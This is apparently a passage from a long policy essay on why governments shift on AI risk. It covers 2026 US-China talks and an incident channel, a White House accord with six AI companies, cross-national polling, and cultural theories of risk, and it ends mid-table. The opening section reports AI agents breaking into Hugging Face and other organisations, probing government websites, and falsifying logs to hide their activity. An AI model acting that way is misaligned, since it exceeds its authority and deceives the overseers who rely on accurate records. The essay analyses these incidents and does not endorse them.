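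The best-known incident, the attack on Hugging Face, came eight weeks later, on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. VOA reported that nearly 700 agents were involved and that they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three organisations, Anadolu Agency reported. Some of those breaches dated back to April, but they were not public in May, so they probably did not influence the Beijing summit.

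Officials seem to have worried about such dangers before there was a famous example. The Wire China relays unconfirmed American reports that the May agenda included unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. On 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) treated the dialogue as already launched. It advised both governments to limit the dialogue to a modest exchange of technical practices and leave out export controls.

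The incidents could still have influenced what the governments agreed next. The May announcement covered only a dialogue, and the incident channel appeared in September. Before the September summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, Arab48 reported.

### What the governments agreed in September

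The two governments published separate statements that match closely, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Each government said it would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China "in November 2026".

The two governments also used different names for the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, not only for AI far more capable than people. It said the two leaders had agreed to use the term. China kept "AI" in its own statement, and its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

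Neither statement defined an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. By mid-November, the governments had still not said which agencies would operate the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

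Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a channel to be useful, each government would first need a system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He thought a likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country, which is roughly what had happened to Hugging Face.

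The September agreement is closest to signing a statement, the second step on the four-step scale of support for cooperation. The governments issued no joint text, but each made nearly the same promise in public. A staffed channel would be a small example of the third step, because both governments would pay for something they run together.

### The accord with six companies

Four days later, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It therefore cannot impose the reporting duty that Triolo thought the channel would need.

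The incidents are a more plausible explanation for the accord than for the dialogue. The accord came after them and concerns how companies control their own systems, which is what had failed. By 25 September OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press. But by then OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for binding rules. The incidents may have affected the White House mainly by changing what the industry asked for, in which case industrial interests were also part of the cause.

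### What November added

On 10 November, at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue. He said Trump had directed the talks and the governments wanted a way to send rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He also expected the talks to cover how each country tests advanced models before release and keeps people in charge of them. Including pre-release testing goes further than the September statements, although an exchange of practices would not oblige either country to test its models.

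Six days later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from data centres abroad that used chips they could not buy. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and ensure that it "always remains under human control", in the words of Global Times (2026). Trump said after the meeting that both leaders thought some minimal safeguards were a good thing. When a reporter asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

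The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails", again without details. The idea was not entirely new, because The Wire China had reported both leaders' interest in AI guardrails after the May summit, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls it a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. Trump's language about regulation did become warmer in November, when he told Fox News that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

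The most specific result was an understanding about military AI, which Bessent described in two ways on television on 20 November. In one version, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the other, neither side would launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. A drone that picked its own target during an operation that a general had approved would violate the first version but might satisfy the second. The second is easier to reconcile with American plans, since the Pentagon had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September.

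The understanding is broader than the one Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But it is known only from an American official's description of a private conversation, and China has not confirmed it. No written statement from the talks mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's account mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems.

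Whether the promised November round took place depends partly on what counts as a round. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, which might count as a round under the American wording. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported beforehand that the formal talks would be on 27 November, as the second round, following the one in New York, but it is unconfirmed whether they happened. At the start of December, Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to The Standard's *Pyongyang's Beijing pivot* (2026).

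### What stayed the same

A few hours before he met Xi, Trump told the other APEC leaders, "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". In the same speech, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that "we have to be very careful in managing", Daily Sabah reported. The day before, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance of AI an "enormous risk" and said international frameworks were overdue.

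Trump's two statements are consistent if he objects to rules that other countries help to write, but not to managing the risk with one rival. American officials had opposed the UN panel on the same grounds. The United States can refuse anything it dislikes in talks with one other government, but it can be outvoted in the General Assembly. The administration showed the same preference over the G20. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the administration had cut back the agenda of the summit it was hosting and saw the event largely as an occasion for Trump and Xi to meet.

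The rivalry also continued. Around the time of the May summit, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In November Trump repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent said the United States must stay ahead. Bessent argued that the military understanding was unrelated to competition, which is plausible because neither side gives up much by promising to keep a person involved in major operations.

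In the earlier inequality, p × r × V > C, C is low for a bilateral incident channel because the channel does not limit what American companies can build or sell, or give any other country a say over them. An administration could therefore accept the channel while believing that catastrophe was very unlikely. In 2026 the administration became more willing to discuss the risk with China, but hardly more willing to give something up to reduce it.

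### Four explanations for the change

The four possible causes of the change are the incidents, trade bargaining, divisions among American officials, and the midterm elections. They can be compared by when each would have changed the government's position and what form the change would have taken.

| Explanation | Expected timing | Expected form | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The incidents | After mid-July | Warnings about accidents, tighter control of developers | The dialogue dates from May |
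| Trade bargaining | At summits and near trade deadlines | One item in a package, handled by trade officials | The talks continued despite new chip restrictions |
| Divisions among officials | When one faction gains influence | Contradictory measures from different departments | The official leading the talks favours the restrictions |
| The midterm elections | Shortly before or after 3 November | Measures that American voters would notice | Few voters would notice an incident channel |

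**Trade bargaining** fits the timing best. Both announcements of cooperation on AI came at summits that were mainly about trade. The summer incidents did not cause the September summit, since Trump had already invited Xi on 14 May to visit on 24 September, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026). The way the talks were organised also fits this explanation. The New York discussion of AI on 20 September was part of trade talks led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). United Daily News reported that officials were preparing the next round through the same trade mechanism.

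The September package also included a plan for $30 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts and a two-month extension of the trade truce, to 10 January 2027. China had a motive to keep talking. CSIS judged in May that Beijing was trying to prevent new tariffs and export controls.

But there is no evidence that either side made a trade concession in exchange for the AI agreement. If the agreement had depended on one, it should have suffered when the United States tightened chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China threatened countermeasures, yet both leaders still promised more cooperation on AI. A weaker version of the explanation is more convincing. Trade summits gave the two governments regular occasions to meet and a reason to announce something friendly, and talks about AI risk required little of either government. This explains the timing, but not why they chose an incident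 channel over, say, a joint conference.

**Officials are divided**, but more over chips than over talks about risk. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent was more hawkish. Yet Bessent led the talks, and his department helped to draft the November restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Lutnick's department issued them. Bessent's role suggests that the dialogue did not belong to a faction that wanted better relations with Beijing, since Lutnick would then be expected to lead it and Bessent to resist.

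The divisions help explain the timing of the restrictions. The chief executive of Nvidia, who shared Lutnick's view of chip sales, had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, and Lutnick faced criticism for his ties to the executive. Bessent later played down the differences, saying in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that officials were all following Trump's instructions. If so, the talks and the restrictions were parts of a single policy of staying ahead of China while reducing the chance of an accident between the two countries.

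**The midterm elections** came almost six months after the agreement to hold a dialogue and 39 days after the announcement of the channel. These dates do not rule out the elections as an explanation, because politicians act in anticipation of elections. The form of the change is a bigger problem for this explanation. Voters in both parties had opposed the unlimited growth of data centres, but Trump kept promoting data centres after the vote. The new Congress was also expected to push him in the opposite direction on China, because Democrats were calling for stricter controls on chip exports.

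The elections could have influenced Trump's friendlier language about regulation on 20 November. So could the growing US technology outages that KJZZ mentions, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Wu Xinbo, an international relations scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, saw no change in Trump's basic approach to China after the elections. He was speaking to a Chinese state newspaper, which had reason to stress continuity, but the record up to that point supports him.

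The **incidents** best explain the content of the September agreement. After agents had run loose, one would expect governments to want a channel for warning each other about runaway agents, and Bessent gave uncontrolled agents as a reason for it. Without a channel, a government could mistake a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, wrote that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking.

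The channel could plausibly have come about without the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Governments have long used hotlines to manage rivalry, and at the same September summit the two countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Officials already negotiating one crisis line could have thought of another. The incidents probably made the channel more urgent and easier to justify, but it is harder to show that they were necessary.

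A fifth possibility is that Trump's confidence in the American lead over China made him more comfortable approving talks, a view held by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. This would help explain why Trump could discuss risk with Xi while still talking about winning. It is hard to test because Trump has claimed to be ahead for as long as the talks have been under way.

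### How far events count as a separate cause

These explanations are compatible. Most likely, improving relations and a full calendar of summits produced the dialogue, and the summer's incidents then gave it a more specific task. Without the incidents, the two governments would probably still have been talking about AI in November, but they might not have agreed on an incident channel. The White House would also have had much less reason to seek an accord with the companies.

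Other governments' responses are a partial check, since the same incidents were reported everywhere. Britain's Labour government warned developers about loss of control that autumn and considered stronger protections. Carney asked for international frameworks, although he may have wanted them anyway. Trump chose a communication channel with Beijing and a promise from six companies. The incidents can explain why several governments paid more attention to loss of control in the same few months, but not why their remedies differed. Those differences follow what each government already thought about regulation and international bodies.

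Events are therefore a separate cause from culture and changes of government, but their effect in this case was limited. They probably raised officials' estimates of the danger and made some undemanding precautions more attractive, but they did not persuade the Trump administration to accept multilateral rules or a binding duty. Even a limited effect makes political causes harder to measure, because a country's position can change from year to year while its government, its rivals and what its industry wants stay the same. Some of the variation within a country that might seem to support the political claim is due to such events.

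## Public opinion across countries and parties

If culture drove national positions on catastrophic AI risk, public opinion should differ between countries in roughly the way government positions do. It should differ much less between supporters of rival parties in the same country, who share most of its moral tradition. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 can roughly test both predictions. They measure three attitudes that are easy to confuse: general unease about AI, belief that it could cause a catastrophe, and support for limits on it. For example, someone who looks forward to AI-designed medicines may still want a law against building superintelligence.

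### General unease

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Across the 25 countries it surveyed in 2025, a median of 34% were mainly concerned, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were mainly excited (Corichi, *Concern and excitement about AI*, 2025). Half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. In Pew's 2026 survey of 37 countries, the median for "mainly concerned" was 37% (Pew Research Center, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026).

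The polling company Gallup also surveyed 37 countries and published a much more positive result in the same month. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of them, more adults felt positive than negative about AI. Both results can be right, because many people who choose Pew's middle option might call themselves positive if they had to pick a side. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports that across 30 countries, an average of 52% said that products and services using AI excited them and 53% said that AI made them nervous, so some people must have said both.

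Unease about AI also changes too quickly to be a fixed cultural trait. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of adults mainly concerned about AI rose by 9 percentage points in Sweden, 8 in Poland and 7 in the Netherlands. Among Americans aged 18 to 34, it rose from 40% to 55% in two years.

### Belief in catastrophe and support for limits

The most useful survey on catastrophic risk is one Politico commissioned from Public First, a London research firm unconnected to the super PAC network of the same name. It polled 12,407 adults in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain from 13 to 15 September 2026. Respondents were given several descriptions of the risk that AI would destroy humanity. More than half in every country chose at least "moderate", and in four of the six the share was close to two thirds, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește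 la nivel global*.

These answers are only a rough guide to p, the probability that people give to a catastrophe, because a "moderate" risk of human extinction might mean 1% to one person and 30% to another. The survey's timing probably raised the numbers too, since former and current Anthropic employees had just warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, but it was the same in all six countries, so it matters less for comparing them.

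Public First also asked people to choose between pausing AI development to reduce the risks, because AI was already good enough, and continuing it for its significant benefits. In every country, more people chose pausing than continuing. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* gives the exact shares who chose the pause in five countries, but mislabels them as the shares who fear AI. They were 50.8% in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the United States and 45.1% in Germany. The margin of error in each country was 2.2 points, so the gap between Britain and Germany is probably real, but the gap between Britain and France may not be.

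Support for a pause does not necessarily mean support for international limits, because respondents were not told whether other countries would pause too. On a more relevant question, majorities in several of the countries said it was acceptable for their own country to fall behind others if that meant a safer and more responsible approach. People who accept this should find a shared limit even easier to accept, since their country would lose less ground to others.

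An international rule also depends on whether people trust other governments to apply it. In 2026 Pew asked 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries whether they trusted China, the United States and the European Union to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports median trust of 43% for China, 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. A year earlier, in 25 other countries, the EU came first and China last. Because the two surveys covered different countries, they do not show that China gained trust. Many answers seem to reflect people's general opinion of China, the United States or the EU more than its AI policy. In Peru, 57% of people with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable view.

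American polls from the same autumn also found both fear of AI and a wish for limits. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that more than 90% of respondents considered guardrails at least somewhat important. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development, not stop it.

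### Whether countries or parties differ more

The next table compares the widest gap between countries with the gap within the United States. The party figures in the first row come from a November 2025 Pew article, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. The last three rows come from the Politico survey, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down that survey's American results by how people voted in 2024.

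| Opinion | Gap between countries | Gap within the United States |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 34 points (United States 50%, South Korea 16%) | 1 point (Democrats 51%, Republicans 50%) |
| AI will widen the gap between rich and poor | At least 33 points (United States 46%, Colombia 13%) | 31 points (liberals above conservatives) |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 6 points (United States 17%, average of the other five 11%) | None (17% on each side) |
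| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 10 points (55% to 65%) | 11 points (left 72%, right 61%) |
| Development should pause | 6 points (Britain 51%, Germany 45%) | 14 points (left 58%, right 44%) |

General unease about AI differs much more between countries than between American parties, but views on pausing AI development differ more between the parties. The two gaps are about the same size on whether AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Party therefore matters most for the attitude closest to policy, which favours the political explanation.

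The comparison is slightly unfair because the first two rows cover dozens of countries and the last three cover only six, all Western. The two most extreme of 25 countries will usually be further apart than the two most extreme of six. A survey that asked the pause question in South Korea, India and Indonesia might find larger differences between countries than between parties.

Question wording also matters. In another poll that month, by the progressive firm Data for Progress, 63% of Republican voters and 72% of Democrats supported a bill that would temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently prohibit superintelligence, Common Dreams reported. Republican support was 19 points higher than in the Politico survey, and the party gap was 9 points instead of 14. The samples differed, but the main reason is probably that Politico's question mentioned the benefits of continuing development,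 a difference in wording that may have changed Republican support by more than the gap between the parties.

There is less evidence on British parties. Dima (2026) says in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* that worry about the pace of AI largely crossed party lines in Europe and Canada. In *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, Dessewffy (2026) found in a nine-country survey that left-wing hostility to AI was common in Britain and the United States but not in continental Europe. The two findings may conflict over Britain, or the British left may be more negative about AI in general without being more supportive of a pause.

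Dessewffy also concluded that geography matters more than ideology. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already harming society, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found a similar divide, with Britons and Australians the most likely to expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. This is some of the best evidence that culturally similar publics have similar views on AI, though people who share a language also share news and films. But the governments of these English-speaking countries split over the Paris statement.

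### Whether American party gaps widened after 2024

In May 2023, 61% of Americans told Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Trump voters were more worried than Biden voters, by 70% to 60%. In the Politico survey of September 2026, the gap was about the same size but reversed, with the left more worried than the right by 72% to 61%.

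On other questions, party differences have moved in both directions. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about AI in daily life when Pew first asked in 2021, but the parties were level by 2025. Party identity made no clear difference to views on a pause in 2023, but the gap was 14 points in 2026. The two pause questions were worded differently, as were the two about catastrophe, and one pair of polls cannot establish a trend.

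A plausible explanation is that people reacted to a change of president. Democrats may worry more about AI when a Republican president oversees it, and Republicans may worry less. Trust in regulation followed this pattern in 2025, when 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Cultural differences can't easily explain a gap that reversed in three years.

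### Party cues and race arguments

Polls like these cannot separate the effect of a leader's words from everything else that happened. To isolate that effect, a pollster could run an experiment, describing the same safety rule to two random halves of a sample and telling only one half that Trump opposes it. The difference in support between the halves would measure the party cue, the effect of knowing where one's own side stands.

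Ordinary polling suggests that the cue was still weak in September 2026. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure. On AI, 73% of Republicans put safety first and 18% put innovation first, though many of them thought Trump's own priority was innovation. Republicans could adopt their party's position if AI became a more familiar party issue, as has happened with other subjects.

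Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested arguments about an AI arms race in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, published as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). All respondents in the experiment read that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. One group also read an argument for keeping America's military lead, another read a warning about the dangers of the race, and a third read an appeal to common humanity, while a control group read no argument. Everyone then rated two policies: investing more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and working hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

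The argument for keeping the lead had little effect on support for military investment or cooperation. The warning reduced support for military investment but did not clearly increase support for cooperation. On average, people weakly agreed with both policies. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, which suggests that many saw no conflict between racing and cooperating.

This experiment is now old, and reading a single paragraph is weak exposure compared with hearing years of speeches about China. Recent polls suggest that the race argument appeals mostly to Trump voters. According to the Ukrainian site Irtafax (2026), almost half of them in the Politico survey said the United States should not give way to other countries in AI, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026)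 reports a poll of Americans as a whole by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important that the government keeps AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

### The Chinese public

Pew's 37 countries do not include China. Ipsos did poll there in 2024, and Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. This difference is larger than any in the table above. But Ipsos polls online, and it warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. They may therefore have more to gain from AI than other Chinese people.

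Optimism about AI products also reveals little about whether people want limits on AI. In April 2023 the Center for Long-term AI in Beijing asked 566 people in China about the open letter that called for a six-month pause on the most powerful models. The centre's director, Yi Zeng, co-wrote the 2020 paper on misunderstandings between East and West. Only about 27% supported the pause, but about 91% wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework for large models. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for the whole country, but they are consistent with people being hopeful about AI and still wanting rules.

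Fear of the authorities may also distort survey answers. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) found that more than 90% of respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly. Support was between 50% and 70% in list experiments, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with, not which ones. AI is a less dangerous subject than the Party, but a question about whether the government regulates AI well is partly a question about the government. Official media may also shape people's sincere opinions, in which case the government's position would be a cause of public opinion rather than a result of it.

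### Why many Asian publics are optimistic

Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The cultural explanation is that Asian traditions make people more comfortable with technology or authority. The main alternative explanations are trust in government, income and experience of economic growth.

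Income is much more closely tied to expectations of job losses than to general concern about AI. In Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026), a median of 55% of people in high-income countries expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 36% in middle-income countries, partly because more people in middle-income countries were unsure. The gap in general concern was smaller, with 40% concerned in high-income countries and 31% in middle-income ones. South Korea is rich but one of the least concerned countries, even though about seven in ten or more of its people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Most South Koreans (61%) are equally concerned and excited.

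Experience of economic growth is a plausible reason for hope about AI, because older people in South Korea and Singapore saw technology help make their countries rich. Ipsos also found that people who are excited about AI tend to be hopeful about the economy. If this were the reason, people who lived through the growth should be more hopeful than the young. In Singapore, young adults are more likely than people over 50 to expect job losses from AI. But the same is true in Canada, France and Sweden, which had no comparable boom, so the age gap may exist because young people have more of their careers at stake.

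Trust in government best fits the differences in opinion between countries. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that 81% of Singaporeans and 76% of Indonesians trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with an average of 54% and 31% in the United States. Someone who expects the authorities to control a technology has less reason to fear it. Singapore is hard to explain by culture because it is close to the United States on the survey measure of cultural distance, though such a broad measure could miss a narrower difference in attitudes to authority.

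Trust might be a product of culture, but it also depends on who is in office and how well they govern. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, found that 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 22% of Greeks. Greece's severe debt crisis in the 2010s could account for much of its distrust. These comparisons of national averages do not prove that trust makes individuals optimistic about AI. Optimism could equally make people less demanding of their governments.

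### Whether governments follow the public

Four countries show how loosely policy follows opinion.

| Country | Public | Rules for frontier developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 48% want a pause; 64% say AI is developing too fast | A voluntary accord, though some states have binding laws |
| Britain | 51% want a pause, the most of six countries | No binding safety rules |
| Germany | 45% want a pause, the least of six countries | Binding duties under EU law |
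| South Korea | 16% mainly concerned in 2025, among the fewest of 25 countries | Binding duties in national law |

The public is more worried about AI in Britain and the United States than in Germany and South Korea, but Germany and South Korea have stricter rules, so public worry does not reliably lead to strict rules. The polls came after the laws, however, and the laws may have reduced worry. Germans may feel less need for a pause because the EU already regulates AI, and South Koreans may be calmer because their government does too. That could explain why the less worried countries have stricter rules, but not why governments elsewhere have failed to adopt them despite public worry.

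Public opinion can't explain the reversals in American AI policy, because it changed little while the policy changed repeatedly. In July 2023, 72% of the American voters in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In October 2026, 64% of Americans told the Associated Press and NORC that AI was developing too fast, and 8% that it was moving too slowly. Between those polls, the federal government introduced safety reporting for the most powerful models, abolished it, and declared a policy of AI dominance.

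In Europe, public opinion and policy moved in opposite directions. Concern rose sharply in Sweden, Poland, the Netherlands and Hungary in the year before the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, argued for more caution with frontier models in September 2026, but she cited clear warnings from the people building the technology.

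Politicians can ignore a worried majority when its members vote on other issues. GZERO Media (2026) reported that in June 2026 just over a third of the 18,000 people Public First polled in 15 countries ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration. But voters who care about AI still need a party that offers a different approach to it. Few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, even though 67% disapproved of Trump's record on it.

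## Cultural differences behind political positions

Voters who never think about AI still affect their country's AI policy through the kind of government they elect. People who value national independence may often choose leaders who distrust international bodies, and those leaders may then refuse to cooperate on AI. Culture would then be acting through politics, which statisticians call mediation. This is the best objection to the political explanation, because evidence that governments' positions follow politics would not count against a cultural cause.

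### How politics can hide the effect of culture

In a hypothetical example, two peoples differ only in how often they elect a sovereignty-minded government, one that dislikes giving outsiders any say over national decisions. Governments of the same type behave alike in office, whichever people elected them.

| | People A | People B |
|---|---|---|
| Elections that produce a sovereignty-minded government | 20% | 60% |
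| How often sovereignty-minded governments refuse to cooperate | 80% | 80% |
| How often other governments refuse | 10% | 10% |
| How often the country refuses overall | 24% | 52% |

The last row is the average of the two refusal rates, weighted by how often each type of government holds office: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24 for People A, and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52 for People B.

A researcher who compares only sovereignty-minded governments will find that both countries refuse 80% of the time. Among the other governments, both refuse 10% of the time. Culture therefore appears to have no effect, even though People B refuses more than twice as often overall because of what its voters value. Culture influences refusals through the type of government, so controlling for that type hides culture's effect.

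Comparing only governments of the same type can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose that a foreign threat makes voters more likely to elect a sovereignty-minded government and also makes any government more likely to refuse to cooperate. People A rarely elects sovereignty-minded governments, so a larger share of those it does elect will have come to power during a threat, and they will refuse more often than People B's. The researcher might then conclude that People A has the less cooperative culture when it actually has the more cooperative one.

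The example only partly supports the cultural explanation. If the researcher studies equal numbers of governments from each people, the type of government accounts for about 50% of the variation in refusals. Culture accounts for about 8%, which is included in the 50%. The rest of the 50% arises because each people sometimes elects one type and sometimes the other. Politics can therefore explain most of the variation even where culture is a real cause. Someone who makes the political claim can accept the example without abandoning that claim, but can't infer from it that culture has no influence.

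Whether real countries resemble the example depends on which part of culture is supposed to explain their governments' positions. Scholars have proposed at least four, which lead to quite different predictions about AI.

### Values and the perception of danger

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that people worry most about dangers that support their idea of how society should work. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues developed a way to measure this with surveys. They place people on two scales, one from hierarchy to egalitarianism and one from individualism to communitarianism. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2011) explains that the two scales together define four worldviews.

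In *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, Kahan describes people in public disputes about risk as consulting their values before they weigh the evidence. On this theory, individualists doubt an environmental danger because, if everyone believed in it, governments would have grounds to restrict commerce. People with hierarchical values hear warnings about the danger as an accusation against those in charge.

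Applied to AI, the theory predicts that individualists and hierarchists will doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe, and that egalitarians and communitarians will find it believable. It also challenges an assumption in the inequality p × r × V > C, which treats the probability of catastrophe (p) and the cost of the remedy (C) as separate. If the theory is right, people who would hate the remedy lower their estimate of the danger.

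Studies of other subjects provide good evidence for this effect. Kahan's *Culture and Identity‐Protective Cognition* reports a study of 1,800 people that looked at why white men worry less than others about many risks. The difference reflected the scepticism of white men with hierarchical and individualistic values. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* found that values even affect what people believe most experts think about climate change, nuclear waste and carrying concealed handguns.

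The study most relevant to AI concerns geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate with technology. Kahan and his co-authors gave American and English participants the same evidence about climate change but varied what they read beforehand. Participants who had read about geoengineering were less divided over whether the evidence was valid than those who had read about limits on emissions. Similarly, an official who dismisses AI risk when the proposed remedy is a global regulator might take it seriously when the remedy is better cyber defence.

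The American record on AI fits the theory less well. The theory predicts that the right should be less worried than the left, but in 2023 the right was more worried, and the two sides later swapped places. A defender could reply that AI had no political meaning yet in 2023. Kahan and colleagues found something like this in a 2009 experiment on nanotechnology, in which people with different worldviews held similar opinions until they read balanced information about its risks and benefits, and then divided. One test of this reply is whether the two sides swap places again when a Democrat is president, which would mean that party explains their fears better than worldview does.

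A more basic limitation is that the theory mainly explains why people in the same country disagree, since all four worldviews exist in every country. It helps explain why a change of government matters, since a new government may hold a different worldview, but not why Canada signed in Paris when the United States did not. The researchers also wrote their scales for Americans, and the scales predict less well elsewhere, which makes countries harder to compare.

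### How publics expect governments to judge evidence

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and public policy at Harvard, focuses on how people expect a government to reason about what they fear, more than on the fears themselves. She calls this a civic epistemology, defined in *Civic Epistemologies* as the culturally specific ways in which publics expect the state's expertise and reasoning "to be produced, tested, and put to use" in decisions.

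Jasanoff's *In the democracies of DNA* (2005) compares how the United States, Britain and Germany regulated abortion, assisted reproduction, stem cells and genetically modified crops. Each country settled these questions in a consistent way, but none was simply cautious or permissive. Britain, for example, was strict about modified crops but had the most permissive rules in Europe on stem cells.

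Fertility treatment shows the three styles most clearly. In the United States, private clinics largely decided which embryo tests to offer, and courts dealt with disputes such as who was a surrogate baby's legal mother. Britain set up an expert authority to license every clinic. Germany banned surrogacy and allowed doctors to create at most three embryos, all of which they had to implant, so that there would be no spare embryos to dispute.

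Jasanoff described these styles nearly two decades before the first rules on frontier AI, so she could not have shaped them to fit those rules. The next table extends them to AI.

| Country | Style in biotechnology | Rules for frontier AI in late 2026 | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
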